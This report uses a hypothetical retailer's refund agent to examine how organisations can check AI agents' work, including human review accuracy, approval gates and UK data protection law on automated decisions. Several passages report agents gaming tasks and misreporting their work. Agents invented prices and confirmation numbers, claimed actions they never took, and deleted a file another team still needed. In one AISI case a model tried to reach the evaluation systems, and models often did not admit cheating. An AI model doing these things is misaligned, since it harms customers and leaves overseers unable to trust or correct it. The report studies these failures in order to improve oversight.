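A correct refund can hide a mistake made on the way, as when the agent copied another customer's address into the email about the kettle. Cao and colleagues measured how often something similar happens in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Its retail tasks involve orders, returns and exchanges, and its airline tasks include bookings and refund requests.

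The benchmark counts a task as a success if the agent reaches the right result. Cao and colleagues checked each success against their four integrity tests, and also asked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one test, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% under the stricter standard, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%. Agents had misdescribed policies, invented prices and confirmation numbers, and told customers that they had done things they had not done.

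GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own transcripts. The researchers then read all 131 suspect airline cases and agreed with its verdict in about 94%. The study gave every failure equal weight, whether it was an unanswered question or a forbidden action. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better.

A checker who looked only at the payment would miss many of these failures, which would be visible in the full conversation. If the retailer's agent failed a tenth as often as GPT-5 did in these tests, about 265 of its 9,800 correct refunds a month would have a hidden fault, more than the 200 refunds it gets wrong.

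The study's results on data leaks are more encouraging, with all three models getting perfect scores for protecting personal data and for referring to the right customer's account. This suggests that such leaks are uncommon, though a benchmark of this size could easily miss a leak that happens once in a thousand cases.

### Improper shortcuts

An agent can also reach a good result by cheating. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a photograph of the damage, and the agent cannot open the file the customer sent. It could falsely record that it had seen the photograph and refund her. If the kettle really was broken, the refund is correct and someone checking the output would have no reason to object, even though the agent would also have refunded a customer who was lying.

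*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts of this kind, including skipping verification steps and inferring answers from nearby data instead of doing the work. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a larger comparison, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks.

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked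 only the free space would have concluded that the agent had done the task properly.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
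| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in its relations with them.

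The retailer cannot apply these rates directly to refunds, because they depend on the 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose. But Google's and Anthropic's newer models cheated much less than some of their older ones, so a retailer that keeps an old model to save money may be accepting more cheating. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cases a month for the refund agent. A random sample of 400 would include about three of them, and a checker who looked only at the refund might pass all three.

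Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do in simulated cyber attacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat by breaking the rules or going outside the task. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

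In one AISI case, staff accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Refund work is very different from hacking, but the case is a reason to give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as passing a request to staff when it cannot open a photograph.

What agents know about the check may also affect whether they cheat. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The retailer has to show its agent the refund policy, but it can choose cases for review at random after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tell from a request whether someone will check it. Checkers can then compare the agent's claims with the trace.

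### Approval gates for a few actions

Some mistakes can't be undone by the time anyone reviews the output. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from places where software developers post. About 17% involved destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the incidents as causing irreversible or critical harm, and 79% as causing no real damage or a loss the user could recover. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Still, the reports suggest that checking afterwards is often soon enough, but too late in a small share of cases.

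The retailer can keep approval gates for those cases and leave everything else to output validation. Gates on every action would be too expensive. In Cao and colleagues' retail tests, agents averaged about seven tool calls per task. At that rate, the refund agent would make about 70,000 calls a month. Even at 20 seconds each, having a person approve them would cost about £9,300, more than the £8,000 the retailer loses to wrong refunds. A person approving that quickly would also catch few mistakes.

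In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of calls were irreversible. If the same share applied to the retailer's 70,000 monthly calls, it would need about 560 approvals a month and could afford £2 for each. The actual number would be much higher because the agent ends every case with an email, which can't be undone. Requiring approval for all irreversible actions would therefore stop every case at least once.

The retailer needs a narrower rule, such as requiring approval only for the 500 refunds above £150. This would cost £1,000 and prevent up to £4,400 of losses. The retailer could also hold any email containing an address that differs from the one on the customer's order. Ordinary software can compare the two. If this rule held 200 emails a month, including all ten exposures, checking them would cost £400, or £40 per exposure prevented, compared with £1,200 per exposure for checking every email.

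Some actions are better prohibited than approved. The UK Government's guidance gives the example of forbidding an agent to send automatically generated reports to a group email address, because the user cannot know who is in the group at any given time. An approver would not know either. Where possible, the retailer can also make an action reversible, for instance by holding refunds for a day before paying them.

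Gates have weaknesses that output checks do not share. The approver often sees only one proposed action, and a £35 refund for a kettle looks sensible even if the agent has opened the wrong order. The approval screen should therefore take the order and the photograph directly from the retailer's systems. If it shows only the agent's summary, an agent that has skipped a step can mislead the approver as easily as it can mislead the customer. Gates also do not measure how often the agent makes mistakes in the cases that never reach them, so the retailer would still need to check a sample of its small refunds.

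Agents sometimes stop without being interrupted. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and about 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic trains its models to stop and ask, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The retailer should therefore build the rules for its gates into the payment and email systems, so that they apply whether or not the agent stops.

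## How well human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

In experiments, people checking for mistakes often miss them, although the calculations so far have assumed that anyone who checks a wrong refund notices the error. Organisations still depend heavily on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems already in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

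### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. A checker with this bias might see the agent's £35 refund, assume that the agent applied the policy properly and barely glance at the photograph of the kettle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A retailer therefore encourages approval if its review screen needs one click to approve a refund and a long form to reject it.

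*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own field, while several of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced refund clerk may do better than the participants in many experiments.

People also miss more when there is less to find, an effect researchers have documented in radiology and airport baggage screening. This is separate from the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in early research cited in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026). In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into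 cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The 51% figure may not apply to the retailer, because checking a refund is very different from judging a cell, but the retailer's errors are much rarer than one in ten, so the same effect could make them easy to miss.

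Repeated requests for permission can cause consent fatigue, which the DRCF warns about. People respond less to alarms after many false ones, and a request to approve a harmless action is much like a false alarm.

Some of these difficulties were known long before AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when something fails. For example, clerks who no longer settle refunds themselves may slowly lose the knowledge that made them good at checking them.

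### Approving requests one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a user might reject a sound plan in favour of another approach, so these figures alone do not prove that users were careless.

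The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a £35 refund on the wrong order.

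If the retailer's staff were as inattentive as these testers, its approval gate for refunds above £150 would lose money. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the gate would prevent about £600 of the possible £4,400 in monthly losses, less than its £1,000 cost. Staff would have to catch at least 23% of the wrong refunds to cover that cost.

Many users avoid approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of this is a deliberate change in how users supervise the agent, since experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt it more often. An organisation that relies on approval requests should still check whether its staff have turned them off.

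### Checking finished work

Someone reviewing finished work usually has more time and context than someone approving a single command. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that those tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

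In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the agent's code beyond running the compulsory tests, but often in a way that could not have revealed the fault. For example, one task required a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases but did not recognise it in five of those.

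The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in another. The retailer can learn more from why participants failed than from the percentage. A checker told only to "review the refund" may work hard without making the comparison that would reveal a mistake, so the instructions should name the comparisons to make, such as the customer's name on the message against the name on the order.

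People can also notice a problem without being able to fix it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

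### Invented references in professional reports

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a 237-page report on its system for enforcing welfare rules, written by the consultancy Deloitte. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, writes that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quote from a federal court judge. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors after publication. Rudge noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book that sounded preposterous and was outside her field.

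Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI, and agreed to return the final instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The failure therefore arose at least partly because people did not carry out the review the firm expected. The client could not have learned this from a policy requiring human review, but might have from a record of who had looked up each reference.

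In 2026, EY Canada withdrew a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes after an investigation by GPTZero, a company that sells reference-checking software, found faulty references. Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* says more than 70% of the 27 references were faulty, while Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* puts the figure at 16 of the 27, or 59%. EY said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

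GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists some of the references individually, and many have broken links. The report that cited them named two partners and a senior manager as its authors, but their seniority did not guarantee that anyone had clicked on the links. One reference was to a McKinsey report that does not exist, and the same invented title had appeared in a blog post six months earlier. A checker who found the title repeated online could have taken that as confirmation, and would have had to look for the McKinsey report itself to discover the problem.

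KPMG, which runs the quarterly survey of how firms control their agents, was similarly embarrassed when it withdrew a report on agentic AI after UBS, the NHS and others said that its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. These cases came to light because outsiders investigated published documents, so they cannot show how often such errors get past reviewers. Nobody outside the retailer could investigate its refunds.

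### Correcting an error rate for missed mistakes

Suppose the retailer's checkers catch 70% of wrong refunds and never flag a correct one. If 2% of its 10,000 monthly refunds are wrong, the checkers will flag only 1.4% of all refunds. The retailer would conclude that its agent makes 140 mistakes a month when it makes 200.

Checkers also raise false alarms, which make the agent look worse than it is. Let p be the true error rate, d the share of wrong refunds that checkers flag, and f the share of correct refunds that they flag by mistake. The apparent error rate, a, is:

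a = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (a − f) ÷ (d − f)

If reviewers catch 70% of mistakes (d = 70%) and raise no false alarms, an apparent error rate of 1.4% implies a true rate of 1.4 ÷ 0.7 = 2%. The table shows how much the apparent rate can vary while the true rate stays at 2%.

| Wrong refunds that checkers flag (d) | Correct refunds flagged by mistake (f) | Apparent error rate | Cases flagged in 400 checks |
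|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 8 |
| 70% | 0% | 1.4% | about 6 |
| 70% | 1% | 2.4% | about 10 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.8% | about 3 |
| 40% | 2% | 2.8% | about 11 |

In the last row, the checkers miss most of the wrong refunds but still make the agent look worse than it is. A manager who saw only the 2.8% figure might think the checkers were being strict.

The corrected error rate is very sensitive to f because correct refunds are so much more common than wrong ones. With an apparent rate of 2.4% and a detection rate of 70%, the corrected rate is 3.4% if f is zero, 2.0% if f is 1% and 0.6% if f is 2%. The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty by having a second person re-examine every flagged case. In a sample of 400, that means about ten extra checks, costing £20. Once the second person has removed the false alarms, the formula becomes p = a ÷ d.

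The correction also applies when checkers find no errors. If 300 checks find none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, but if checkers catch only 70% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.4%.

The formula corrects the estimate but does not identify the wrong refunds that staff missed. If staff caught every wrong refund, checking 400 large requests would prevent losses of £3,520 a month. At a detection rate of 70%, it would prevent about £2,460, which is still about three times the £800 cost of checking.

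### Measuring a reviewer's accuracy

To use the correction, the retailer has to know how often its checkers miss mistakes. One way to find out is to take old cases in which it knows the refund was wrong, put copies into the review queue with the payment disabled, and count how many the checkers flag. Staff should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones.

If checkers flag 70 out of 100 planted errors, the Wilson formula gives a range for d of about 60% to 78%. An apparent rate of 1.4% would then mean a true rate between about 1.8% and 2.3%, before allowing for chance in the sample of refunds. If they flag 14 out of only 20 planted errors, the range is 48% to 85%, too wide to be much use.

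The planted errors should resemble the real ones, and some should be correct refunds whose emails contain another customer's address. If all of them are wrong amounts, the retailer won't learn how well its staff spot leaks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that tests with planted defects can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, though its experiments used AI reviewers.

One reason may be that planting errors makes them more common. Adding 100 planted errors to a month's 400 checks would raise the share of wrong cases from 2% to about 22%, and people catch a larger share of errors when there are more of them. Adding eight a month would raise the share of wrong cases only to about 4%. The retailer would then need a year to collect nearly 100 results, but the test would be closer to ordinary working conditions.

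Organisations can also measure detection without planting errors, by having a second person check the same outputs. Suppose two people independently check the same 1,200 refunds. Each finds 17 wrong refunds, and 12 of these appear on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 17, which suggests that the second person catches about 71% of errors. The estimated total number of errors is 17 × 17 ÷ 12, or about 24. Together they found 22, so both probably missed about two. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

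The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss different things. If both overlook addresses in emails and notice large overpayments, their lists will overlap more. With 15 errors on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would fall to about 19, and the retailer would think its reviewers were better than they are. Planted errors can reveal the kinds of mistake that both reviewers miss, so the retailer could use both methods.

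Two reviewers can also catch more mistakes than one if the retailer investigates whenever either of them objects. If each independently catches 70% of mistakes, together they will catch 91%, although false alarms will nearly double. Majority voting is riskier. Epping and colleagues point out that when each person misses more than half of the rare cases, a majority vote misses even more. For example, if three people each catch 49%, a majority vote will catch slightly over 48%.

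### Which remedies help

Experiments give mixed support for showing reviewers the evidence beside an agent's answer to help them catch mistakes. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with this screen and 73% with an ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

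With the new screen, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds, down from 271. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, since the screen ticked every requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even if it was not. The results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants, but they are a good reason not to put the agent's own ticks on a review screen.

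Showing reviewers evidence has worked better in checks of legal paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. The assistant gave citations with its findings. People using it made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer on the debtor's address. They also worked faster on most requirements. The comparison group had no AI help, so the study does not isolate the effect of the citations. It suggests AI help can work well when each question is narrow and has an answer in a document. The retailer can set up its checks this way, with the order and payment record on the screen.

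The evidence that smaller caseloads help reviewers catch mistakes is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, which suggests that shorter queues would help, but even early in a session they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Time per case may matter as much as the number of cases. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the fault. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) lists enough time among the conditions for human oversight, along with relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the AI's output. The retailer's budget assumes that a clerk will review 12 cases an hour, which leaves little time to pursue a suspicion.

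Knowledge of the work seems to help more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in the programming experiment fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to an AI's incorrect answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the gap.

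There is somewhat better evidence for giving people feedback on their own mistakes. After the first round of the programming experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they got better at recognising faults. Practice could explain part of the improvement, because every participant received the feedback. The effect of a single visible failure may be very brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from only six people.

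Epping and colleagues tested feedback more rigorously, by randomly dividing 290 users of a medical image-sorting app into groups. The app told users whether they were right on some cases but not others. In the cases with feedback, some groups saw 20% cancerous cells and others 50%, while the cases without feedback always contained 20%. Users who saw 50% missed fewer cancerous cells in the cases without feedback but raised more false alarms. This would suit the retailer, since a second person can dismiss a false alarm for £2. It could give its checkers regular practice on cases where half are wrong, and keep these separate from the planted errors it uses for measurement.

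In the same experiment, asking how likely a cell was to be cancerous worked better than asking for a yes or no. When the researchers pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people, the group missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When they pooled probabilities and adjusted them using cases with known answers, the group missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Getting nine opinions on every refund would be too expensive. A cheaper option, which the experiment did not test, is that one checker could estimate the probability that a refund is wrong and send anything above, say, 20% to a colleague.

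There is also some evidence for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that features designed to make people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. They do not always prevent it. The cadets and members of the public had also given their own answer first, and some still switched to a wrong one. For refunds, the checker would read the customer's message, the order and the policy, then enter an amount before seeing the agent's figure. This comes close to doing the agent's job again, so the retailer might reserve it for large refunds.

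None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation is a reasonable precaution because attention fades during long monitoring, and it would keep clerks in practice by letting them settle some refunds themselves. The retailer could test this by rotating half of its checkers for a few months and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

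## When UK data protection law requires human involvement

UK data protection law gives people extra rights when an organisation makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. It does not require a person to approve everything an AI agent does, but an organisation that checks only a sample of its agent's outputs needs to know which decisions give people those rights.

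The rules on human involvement are in the UK GDPR, the main UK law on personal data. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a system that allows automated decisions with safeguards.

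While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision used special category data, such as health records. The old right already had an exception for decisions needed for a contract, so the change may matter less to lenders than the charity suggested.

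The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will stay available until the new one is final. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final text later in the year, followed by a code of practice that the ICO must by law produce. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The details could therefore change, and ministers can also redefine "meaningful human involvement" and "similarly significant effect" through regulations that Parliament approves.

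### Which decisions the rules cover

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) sets out three conditions: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved in making it.

The ICO's view is that a system makes a decision when it evaluates personal information, but not when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A program that refunds every unopened item returned within 30 days arguably only applies such a rule. The retailer's agent probably makes decisions, because it assesses a customer's message and photograph against the policy.

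A decision is significant if it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives examples of both, including refusing a benefit, setting a tax bill and freezing a bank account. The table compares three decisions an agent might make alone.

| Decision | Is it significant? | Does the organisation need the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
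| Refuse a £35 refund for a kettle | Probably not, for most customers | Probably not |
| Refuse an online loan application | Yes, the ICO uses this as an example | Yes |
| Reject a job application | Yes, the ICO gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example | Yes |

The first row is the least certain. A customer with a faulty kettle usually has a legal right to some remedy, so refusing her arguably has a legal effect, although a wrong refusal does not remove that right. The ICO also says that the same decision can affect some people much more than others. Losing £300 on a faulty fridge could be serious for a customer who is short of money, and the retailer cannot tell from an order which customers are. Unless an organisation can confidently identify the people who would be seriously affected, the ICO tells it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

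The agent's role would become more clearly significant if it also began labelling customers as suspected fraudsters and the retailer used the labels to refuse them credit. The ICO's list of effects to consider includes creditworthiness and reputation, and mentions scores that affect how much others trust a person. It also includes discriminatory offers, which might cover an agent that offered smaller refunds to customers it judged unlikely to complain. The law firm Slaughter and May suggests in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that examples like these could bring more kinds of decision, and more industries, within the rules.

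### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The Act does not fully define meaningful human involvement. It only requires organisations to consider how far they reached a decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Under the ICO's draft, the human involved should review the decision, take account of the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did.

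The person also has to act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement even though software prompted it.

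The test applies to the decision, so it does not require anyone to approve each action that led to it. Output validation can meet the test if a qualified person reviews every output before it takes effect. But the criteria cover only the reviewer's position and conduct, so a clerk with training, authority and all the relevant records could meet them and still miss errors, as reviewers in experiments often did.

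Organisations can easily misjudge whether they meet the test. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

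The mistake can happen when an agent shortlists job applicants. Suppose it reads 500 applications and passes the 20 it ranks highest to a manager, who studies them carefully and picks one. The manager has made a real decision about those 20 people, but the agent rejected the other 480 without anyone reviewing its ranking.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

If the retailer checks 400 of its 10,000 monthly requests, no person is involved in the other 9,600 decisions. The ICO's draft says that ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because it leaves some decisions unchecked. If refunds were significant decisions, the 9,600 would count as solely automated. So would any of the 400 that staff checked only after the agent had told the customer the result.

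For ordinary refunds this probably has no legal consequence, and the retailer can still choose its sample based on cost and measurement. For loans and job applications, it can either have a person properly review every decision or provide the safeguards. A better-designed sample does not remove that choice, because even if staff checked the riskiest 20% of loan applications, no person would have considered the decisions on the other 80%.

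### The four safeguards

An organisation that makes significant decisions about people by automated means alone must give them information about those decisions and let them put their side of the case. It must also let them contest the result and get a person to intervene.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that a general privacy notice does not provide enough information. A refused loan applicant might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The ICO also recommends using a system that can produce an audit trail of the main decision points. For an agent, this audit trail would have to come from the trace, so a lender that does not store traces may struggle to explain a refusal.

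Unlike human involvement, human intervention comes after the decision, at the affected person's request. The reviewer needs the original data and anything the person has added, and must be able to change the decision. Spot checks do not count as human intervention because the person does not request them. The organisation must respond within one month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

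Suppose the retailer also sells goods on credit, and a second agent decides 1,000 credit applications a month. It refuses 300, 30 of them wrongly. A proper review takes 20 minutes and costs £8, so reviewing every application would cost £8,000 a month. If the retailer relies on the safeguards instead, and a third of the refused applicants ask for a human review, it will pay £800 for 100 reviews, plus the cost of explaining its decisions.

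The cheaper option leaves more mistakes in place. If wrongly refused applicants are no more likely than others to ask for a review, a person will review only 10 of the 30 cases. The other 20 applicants will not get the credit they should have received, even though their legal rights were respected. Checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals would help the retailer estimate how many such cases exist, but would not satisfy the law by itself. The ICO also advises organisations to track how often human reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

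Having a person review only the 300 refusals would cost £2,400. The 700 approvals would probably still need the safeguards, because the UK GDPR covers significant effects of any kind, whereas the Act's separate rules for law enforcement cover only adverse ones. Few people granted credit would ask for a review, though.

### The stricter rule for special category data

Special category data includes information about a person's health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, an organisation may not make it by automated means alone unless one of two conditions in Article 22B is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that there is a substantial public interest of a kind the law recognises, and the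 decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

Agents make this rule harder to follow because they read free text. An applicant for credit might explain that she missed two payments during cancer treatment. If the agent takes that into account, even in her favour, it has used health data in a significant decision. Few retailers could show a substantial public interest in selling goods on credit. The simplest solution is to send any application that mentions health to a member of staff, but the agent has to recognise such applications reliably.

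An agent can also infer special category data that nobody gave it, such as by guessing a customer's religion from what she buys. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 Tech Futures report on agentic AI, advises organisations to assess whether their agents could do this. If so, they need a lawful basis for the inference, or could use technical measures to restrict it.

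### Duties that apply to every case

Other data protection duties are already law and apply to a £35 refund as much as to a loan. The Tech Futures report discusses how agents affect these duties. Reports in the series draw on desk research, interviews and forecasting methods, and the ICO says they are early thinking and "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations".

Data minimisation means using only personal data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The ICO says an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people it interviewed disagreed about how tightly to apply this, since an agent with more context may perform better. The refund agent, for example, needs to know about earlier claims to notice a third broken kettle in a month. A count of those claims would probably be enough,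 and the retailer could supply one without giving the agent access to the customer's whole purchase history.

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to be clear about why it collects personal data, and restricts later uses that do not fit that purpose. For example, if a customer sent a retailer a photograph of a broken kettle to support a claim, an agent that noticed an old cooker in the background and added her to a marketing list would be using the photograph for a different purpose. The ICO warns organisations against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. However, the 2025 reforms give organisations more room to reuse personal data for AI training and development, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

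Personal data must also be accurate. The ICO points out that when an agent has a memory, one mistake can lead to many more. If the refund agent wrongly recorded that a customer had lied about a delivery, it might flag her next three claims as suspicious.

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using an agent in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment sets out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. Even the retailer's refund agent could create a high risk, for example by revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner.

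The organisation remains responsible for all of this. When the ICO turned to agents in October 2026, its representative Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's report on advertising adds that organisations using a supplier's system need evidence of how it handles data, not just contractual assurances.

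### Whether existing law can cope with agents

In a 2026 study, law professor Ana Beduschi argues that the GDPR remains an appropriate framework for agents but is not enough by itself. According to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she proposes that organisations also document their agents, make them auditable, assess their impact and keep monitoring them, with human oversight that depends on how much the agent does alone.

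The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) takes the opposite view, that privacy law needs rethinking because of agents. Existing laws assume that people can consent to known uses of their data and that organisations can state a purpose in advance. An agent that pursues an open-ended goal and chooses its own steps undermines both assumptions.

This objection is weak for the refund agent, because the retailer can state the agent's purpose in a sentence and chooses its tools. It is much stronger for a general assistant with access to a company's email, files and calendar. Nobody could list beforehand what personal data the assistant will need, so the company must either describe the assistant's purpose vaguely or restrict it until it is less useful. Beduschi's proposals would help an organisation find out what such an assistant had done with people's data,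 but would not help it decide what purpose to state at the start.

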